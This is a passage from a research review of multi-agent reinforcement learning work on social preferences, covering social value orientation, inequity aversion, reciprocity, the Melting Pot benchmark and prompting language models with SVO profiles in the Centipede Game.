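The experiment doesn't support that conclusion well, because the mixed and uniform populations also differ in their average targets. The best mixed populations averaged 75 degrees, and no uniform population was tested at 75 degrees, where one might have done just as well. The only average that both kinds share is 45 degrees, and the differences there are small. In HarvestPatch, mixed populations earned 764 and uniform ones earned 666, with a standard deviation of 236 between populations. In Cleanup, both kinds earned almost nothing.

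Comparing mixed populations with each other is a cleaner test of diversity, since their targets varied in spread. Median return rose clearly with the mean target. A wider spread helped slightly in HarvestPatch when the mean was high (p = 0.030), but had no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup (p = 0.30). The range of spreads was narrow, so diversity could still have a larger effect.

Guo and colleagues later trained uniform groups at five angles. In their version of Cleanup, the returns at 0, 22.5, 45, 67.5 and 90 degrees were 0.02, 0.06, 51, 1,060 and 1,411. Most of the gain came between 45 and 67.5 degrees, without any diversity, so the average target clearly matters a lot. Returns kept rising up to 90 degrees, so these results give no reason to think that a uniform group at 75 degrees would beat uniform altruists. Guo and colleagues trained no mixed groups, so whether diversity also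 helps is still unknown.

The targets changed how individual agents behaved. McKee and colleagues examined one mixed population per game, with a mean target of 75 degrees. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets cleaned more and more often left for the river while they could still see apples. In HarvestPatch, they more often spared the last apple in a patch and kept farther away from other agents, which spread the harvesting over more patches. Agents generally acted somewhat more selfishly than their targets specified.

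Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, tested whether a mix of social value orientations is useful for training. They used a simpler reward, own reward × cos θ* + others' average × sin θ*, so an agent at 90 degrees maximizes what others earn. They trained four agents with target angles (θ*) of −15, 0, 60 and 75 degrees, where an agent with a negative angle gains when others lose. In grid versions of Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents learned clearly different mixes of cooperation and defection, while four selfish agents behaved alike.

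Madhushani and colleagues then trained a selfish newcomer against each set of four and tested it with unfamiliar partners. Scores were scaled so that 1 is the best result of any agent tested. Practice with the diverse set gave the best score only in Stag Hunt, at 0.876 against 0.856 for practice with the selfish set. With three training runs, a difference this small may be chance. In Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, practice with the selfish set gave better scores. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the diverse agents cooperated or defected regardless of what their partner did, so the newcomer learned always to defect. Partners with different preferences therefore help an agent learn when cooperation increases its reward only if they also respond to what it does.

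### Agents with unequal means

The agents of McKee and colleagues had different preferences but the same abilities, and an apple was worth the same to all of them. When abilities or the value of rewards differ, an agent may be poor because it can't earn more, not because others exploit it. Demir and colleagues show that comparing raw rewards can then push the poorer agent to defect. In their example, a Prisoner's Dilemma, prisoner B has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence.

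| Choices | Payoffs of A and B | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −6 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| A cooperates, B defects | −3, −5 | 0, 1 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 0, −8 | 1, 0 |
| Both defect | −2, −7 | 0.33, 0.33 |

If both cooperate, B's sentence is 5 years longer than A's. If B defects, B's sentence is one year shorter and the gap shrinks to 2 years. With an envy weight of 1, B's utility is −6 − 5 = −11 for cooperating and −5 − 2 = −7 for defecting, so envy raises the temptation to defect from 1 to 4. The guilt penalty also falls on the wrong agent, because A still has the shorter sentence when B exploits A.

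Demir and colleagues first scale each agent's payoffs to its own range, so that its worst outcome counts as 0 and its best as 1. For A, one year in prison is two thirds of the way from −3 to 0, which gives 0.67. The scaled payoffs are equal when both cooperate, and B would be ahead if it then defected, so envy no longer gives B a reason to defect. In games with many steps, the range runs from the lowest to the highest smoothed reward the agent has had so far. But an agent that others have always exploited has a low maximum, so scaling can make its poor results look normal.

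They also multiply the social term by a weight for each type of agent, which is larger for agents with more impact on the environment. In Harvest with inequity aversion, for example, the weight was 4 for agents that earned less per apple and 6 for those that earned more. Finally, they limit the information that agents use. An agent learns another agent's scaled reward when that agent is in view, and otherwise relies on the most recent estimate held by an agent it can see. Agents therefore do not need constant access to every agent's reward, but they still have to share reward information with each other.

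Demir and colleagues tested this in Harvest with ten agents, where an apple was worth 0.5 to half of them and 1.5 to the other half. With ordinary inequity aversion, the envy penalty for low-reward agents was so large that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. With ordinary SVO and a target of 45 degrees, low-reward agents targeted high-reward agents with their beams, because temporarily removing them from the game narrowed the gap. The modified versions eliminated this targeting and led to less aggression.

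They also used Coins, a two-player game in which a player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin is their color. When coins were worth more to one agent than to the other, selfish agents took every coin and earned about zero on average. Inequity aversion helped somewhat, and with the modified version both agents learned to take only coins of their own color.

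These results, from ten trials per condition, are good evidence that raw comparisons can backfire. They are weaker evidence of which of the three changes matters most, because the main experiments apply all three together. The multipliers are also set by hand, which is the problem Wang and colleagues had tried to solve.

### Expected rewards and an agent's own yardstick

Comparing agents by their past rewards can mislead even when the agents are equally able. In Cleanup, an agent that has just eaten looks better off than one that is cleaning, even though apples will soon grow for the cleaner. Wei and colleagues designed forward-looking agents to avoid this mistake, in a paper posted in July 2026 in the format of a 2022 conference. In a hard two-player version of Cleanup where the cleaning action fails half the time, both agents learned to clean in 9 of 10 runs, compared with 2 of 10 with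 inequity aversion.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) also accounts for future rewards, and its agents don't need to see each other's rewards. Each agent learns a model of its own reward and applies it to what it observes the others see and do, to estimate what it would have earned in their place. One version adds an estimate of what the agent could expect to earn from the other's position onwards. The agents then use these estimates in an ordinary social preference.

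Mohamed and colleagues trained groups of five in Cleanup and tested each method on eight new seeds. In the most productive group, each agent used the others' true rewards and valued their average. The group collected 1,530 apples per episode, but its poorest agent earned nothing, and the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning. Inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards and the look-ahead collected about 12 per cent fewer apples, but each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. All five had the same kind of preference, so diverse preferences aren't necessary for an even split.

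In these experiments, agents saw the whole map. When Mohamed and colleagues restricted the view to a window around each agent, as in most earlier work, cooperation among the inequity-averse agents collapsed. The look-ahead caused this because it estimated each agent's prospects from a window that showed a different part of the map. Agents that valued the others' average outcome kept cooperating if the estimates were used directly in the policy update, without changing the reward.

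Using an agent's own reward to estimate the rewards of others also helps when agents value things differently. If an apple is worth 1 to one agent and 2 to its neighbor, the first agent counts the neighbor's apples at 1 each. It therefore compares numbers of apples, which avoids the false gap that Demir and colleagues remove by scaling. In a test where two of the five agents valued apples at 2, estimated rewards gave a more even division than true rewards and left the poorest agent better off, with a similar collective return. The two agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others under every method, so their returns were about twice as high.

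## The Cooperative AI agenda and tests with unfamiliar partners, 2020 to 2026

Most of the agents described so far played only with partners they had trained with, in groups where one designer set every agent's reward. Outside a simulator, an agent may meet agents that other people built for different purposes. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a research program that includes such encounters. It defines Cooperative AI as research that tries to help individuals, both human and machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare.

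They thought machine learning researchers had focused too much on games such as chess, Go and two-player poker, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. By their rough count, such games accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the citations to multi-agent work in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, compared with 2 per cent in economics papers.

### Four capabilities and their downsides

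Dafoe and colleagues sort the capabilities that cooperation needs into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and illustrate them with small games.

To illustrate understanding, suppose two researchers, Row and Column, each choose to work on problem C or problem D. Column prefers C whatever Row does, while Row wants to work on the same problem as Column. Row earns 1 if they match. If they don't, Row earns −0.1 for choosing C and 0 for choosing D. If Row thinks Column is equally likely to choose either, Row expects to earn 0.45 from C and 0.5 from D. Row therefore chooses D while Column chooses C, and both do worse than if Row had known what Column wanted.

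In a Stag Hunt, each player needs to know both the payoffs and what the other intends to do. Communication solves the problem of knowing intentions, since a player who announces "stag" and is believed does best by hunting the stag. Talk is less useful in Chicken, where both players would like to claim that they won't swerve. But if one player can make a binding commitment to drive straight, the other's best option is to swerve. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one player can solve the problem by committing to cooperate if and only if the other does. Institutions, which here include informal norms as well as laws, can make such commitments possible or change the payoffs.

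The capabilities that help agents cooperate can also do harm. Firms can cooperate on prices at their customers' expense. An agent that understands another's weaknesses can use them to threaten it, and a device that makes promises credible can also make threats credible. Cooperation also often depends on coercion, as when groups punish free riders or envious agents fine each other in Harvest. Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill are beneficial overall. One of their arguments is that gains in coercive skill largely cancel out when everyone makes them, while gains in cooperative skill add up. This argument is less reassuring if only a few actors make the gains.

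### Where social rewards fit in

Four of the agenda's eight authors (Edward Hughes, Kevin McKee, Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel) had also worked on the 2018 inequity aversion paper, but social rewards play a small part in the agenda. Dafoe and colleagues cite inequity aversion in a list of work on how norms emerge among learning agents. They cite social influence as an example of agents developing their own means of communication, and again for the argument that listeners can ignore messages that don't help them. They don't cite the paper on social value orientation, although Hughes, McKee and Leibo co-wrote it.

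One reason may be the agenda's scope. Dafoe and colleagues take agents' fundamental preferences as given and leave it to alignment research to match them to the owner's. Inequity aversion and SVO change those preferences. The two approaches are compatible if the extrinsic reward represents the owner's interests and the social reward is only a training device that serves them. The owner would then need to check whether training with the social reward increases the extrinsic reward the agent earns.

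An owner who controls only one agent often does worse if that agent maximizes the group's total reward instead of its own. In the agenda's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn 0 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 1.5 while the cooperator loses 0.5. An agent that maximizes the pair's total cooperates with a cooperator and earns 1, where a selfish agent would defect and earn 1.5. It also cooperates with a defector, because that raises the total from 0 to 1, and it loses 0.5 where a selfish agent would break even.

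An agent that feels guilt gives up fewer points in this game. If its guilt weight is above 0.25, it cooperates with a cooperator, because its guilt at being 2 points ahead would outweigh the half point it gains by defecting. If it knows that its partner will defect, it defects too, since it would have no lead to feel guilty about. In a grid game, however, it would have to recognize a defector by observation, which an agent trained only with cooperators may never have learned to do. Its owner also still gives up the half point whenever the partner cooperates. If every owner builds a selfish agent to avoid that loss, they all end up with 0, so the owners now face a social dilemma themselves.

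This objection is no longer persuasive if one designer controls the whole group, for example all the robots in a warehouse. The designer then cares about the group's total reward, and no member is trying to exploit the others. Dafoe and colleagues similarly distinguish an individual perspective, where the aim is to achieve one party's goals, from a planner perspective, where the aim is the welfare of a population. Social rewards are easiest to justify from the planner perspective, provided that no outsiders join the group.

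### Learned reciprocity

Another answer is to make cooperation conditional. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) argued in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* that selfish learners can exploit groups trained on collective reward. They wanted an equivalent of tit-for-tat for games in which cooperating takes many steps. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move.

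Their groups contain a selfish *innovator* and one or more *imitators*. An imitator receives the game's reward plus an intrinsic reward of

−(N_imitator − N_innovator)²

where N measures how nice each agent has recently been. In one version the designer defines niceness by hand, for example as the amount of waste an agent has cleaned. In the other, the imitator learns to estimate how much each of the innovator's actions raises or lowers the imitator's own future reward, and adds up these effects with older ones fading. It then applies the same estimate to its own actions. The imitator doesn't need to see anyone else's reward, but it does need access to the innovator's observations and actions, and both must have the same abilities and payoffs.

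In Cleanup, a group of one innovator and four imitators earned far more than a group of five selfish agents. The innovator periodically went to clean the river, and several imitators joined it. In Harvest, selfish agents collected their apples, on average, a tenth of the way through the episode. At a perfectly even pace, the average would be halfway through. Groups with imitators harvested more sustainably and earned more.

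Two further tests support reciprocity as the explanation. Imitators that copied the innovator's general way of acting, without the niceness reward, did no better than selfish agents. When Eccles and colleagues continued training an innovator that had learned to cooperate, this time among copies of itself, cleaning and returns quickly fell because there were no longer imitators to make cooperation worthwhile.

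This only partly answers the objection about owners. In Cleanup and Harvest, four of the five agents were imitators, so whoever built them controlled most of the group. A single imitator faced a selfish learner only in the two-player game Coins. The pair did better than two selfish agents, but didn't reach the near-perfect cooperation of an earlier method that switches between a cooperative and a defecting policy. Eccles and colleagues think the earlier method's sharper response gave the partner a clearer lesson. Such a lesson only has an effect if the partner is still learning, or can at least adjust.

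### Melting Pot

A designer may not know whether an agent will be in the majority. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a carmaker whose self-driving cars might be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. The cars have to cope with unfamiliar drivers, and traffic also has to work if every car behaves like the carmaker's.

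Melting Pot tests agents with background players they never met in training. Agents can train in a game for as long as their designers like, but they can't learn during the test. Their score is their own average return, excluding that of the background players. In some tests they are visitors, outnumbered by the background players, and in others they are the majority. A further test fills every place with copies of one agent.

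Leibo and colleagues trained three learning algorithms on 21 games. Except in games of pure conflict, they trained each algorithm both on selfish rewards and on a "prosocial" reward that gave every agent the group's average. The benchmark didn't include inequity aversion, social influence or SVO. The results below are for V-MPO, the algorithm with the best overall score. The Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt are eight-player grid versions.

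| Game and partners | Selfish | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up, training partners | 0 | 188.6 |
| Clean Up, copies of one agent | 0.9 | 13.5 |
| Open-field Harvest, training partners | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| Open-field Harvest, copies of one agent | 16.3 | 65.9 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, training partners | 7.3 | 18.6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, six agents with two defectors | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, one agent with seven cooperators | 21.3 | 6.0 |
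| Stag Hunt, training partners | 26.8 | 25.4 |
| Stag Hunt, one agent with seven hare hunters | 20.8 | 3.7 |

With their training partners, prosocial agents did much better in three of the four games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two defectors in a group of eight cut the prosocial agents' return by two thirds, to slightly below that of selfish agents. The other two algorithms showed the same pattern. In Stag Hunt, a prosocial visitor did badly among players who hunted hares, where the right response is to hunt hares as well.

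Leibo and colleagues explain such failures by saying that prosocial agents learn only to cooperate, so defectors can exploit them. This doesn't explain the result with seven cooperators. A selfish visitor does well by exploiting the cooperators, but a prosocial visitor should still earn about as much as it did with its cooperative training partners, and it earned a third of that. Some prosocial agents may have become lazy agents, and others may have learned to rely on the habits of particular partners. The test with copies in Clean Up also suggests this, since return fell from 188.6 to 13.5 when all players were the same agent, presumably because the original group had divided the work between specialists.

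Across the whole suite, prosocial agents scored lower than selfish ones. But the background players generally earned more when their visitors were prosocial, and their earnings were usually distributed at least as equally. Making a visitor prosocial therefore disadvantages its owner and benefits strangers, which is the incentive problem described above.

These figures come from one training run per algorithm and game. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to over 50 games and 250 test scenarios, and used three runs. Prosocial agents again did worse than selfish ones overall. But in Clean Up, only prosocial agents were significantly better than agents acting at random, and they also did best in several other dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and open-field Harvest. The Stag Hunt result is more favorable to them than in 2021. Both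 the scenarios and the training setup had changed, and the new setup alone may have been enough to reorder the algorithms. V-MPO dropped from first to second place, behind a simpler method that now normalized rewards. The size of the gap between selfish and prosocial agents is therefore uncertain. Agapiou and colleagues conclude that to do well throughout the suite, an agent would have to balance self-interest and prosociality according to circumstances, which a fixed weight on other agents' rewards can't do.

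### Reputation and human players

People adjust how much they cooperate depending on who they are with, partly by keeping track of who contributes. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, used this to compare learning agents with human players in Cleanup. Earlier researchers had tried many social rewards in the game, but none had checked them against people playing it. Experimenters can easily change whether players can recognize each other, but most of these rewards are hard to test with people because an experimenter can't change how guilty someone feels or how altruistic they are for an hour.

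Groups of five people played either with identifiable figures or anonymously. They kept the river clean when they could tell players apart and track each one's contributions over time. Anonymous groups contributed little and failed.

The artificial agents received information about how much each player had cleaned, along with an intrinsic reward based on it. This reward penalized an agent mainly for contributing less than the group average, and to a lesser degree for contributing much more than the others. It resembles inequity aversion, except that agents compare their work rather than their income. Like the people, the agents cooperated when identifiable and failed to cooperate when anonymous.

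The match on anonymity is weak evidence for the model, because Hughes and colleagues chose a reward that depends on knowing who contributed. They don't claim that the model is the only possible explanation, or that reputation is necessarily what drives people in this game. Both people and agents also took turns at the river, when they could have split the work by territory. This similarity is more informative, because the reward favors roughly equal contributions but doesn't specify how to achieve them.

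### Language models with a prompted preference

Researchers can give a language model a social preference by describing it in a prompt. Unlike a social reward, which changes an agent's policy during training, a prompt leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and its effect ends when the prompt is removed.

In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) tested such prompts in the Centipede Game. Two players take turns deciding whether to take or pass. The pot is 40 at the first turn and grows by 40 each turn until the sixth. Whoever takes ends the game and gets 75 per cent of the pot, and the other player gets the rest. Taking at the first turn gives the taker 30 and the other player 10, while taking at the sixth gives them 180 and 60, so both players gain from waiting. But a selfish player would take at the last turn,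 so a selfish opponent who expects this would take one turn earlier, and so on back to the first. If nobody takes, the players get nothing in one version of the game and split the pot equally in the other.

Saponara and colleagues gave eight language models the SVO profiles of over 300 people who had played these games, and compared the models' probability of taking at each turn with the people's. Without a profile, most models behaved much more predictably than people. In the fair-ending game, GPT-5.1 always passed, while the later GPT-5.4 always took from the third turn on. With profiles, the average error fell from 0.46 to 0.28 in the fair-ending game and from 0.32 to 0.24 in the other. More prosocial profiles made models less likely to take at almost every turn, as in people.

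The remaining errors are large. In the game that can end with nothing, an agent that flips a coin at every turn matches the human data better than six of the eight models. GPT-5.4 Mini matches the human data best in the fair-ending game, but its chance of passing a comprehension test on the game was below 23 per cent. A close fit to human choices is therefore not good evidence that a model has worked out what a prosocial player would do.

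Saponara and colleagues also gave the models the standard SVO questionnaire without a profile. The answers depended on the wording of the prompt and the order of the options, so the models didn't appear to have stable social preferences of their own.
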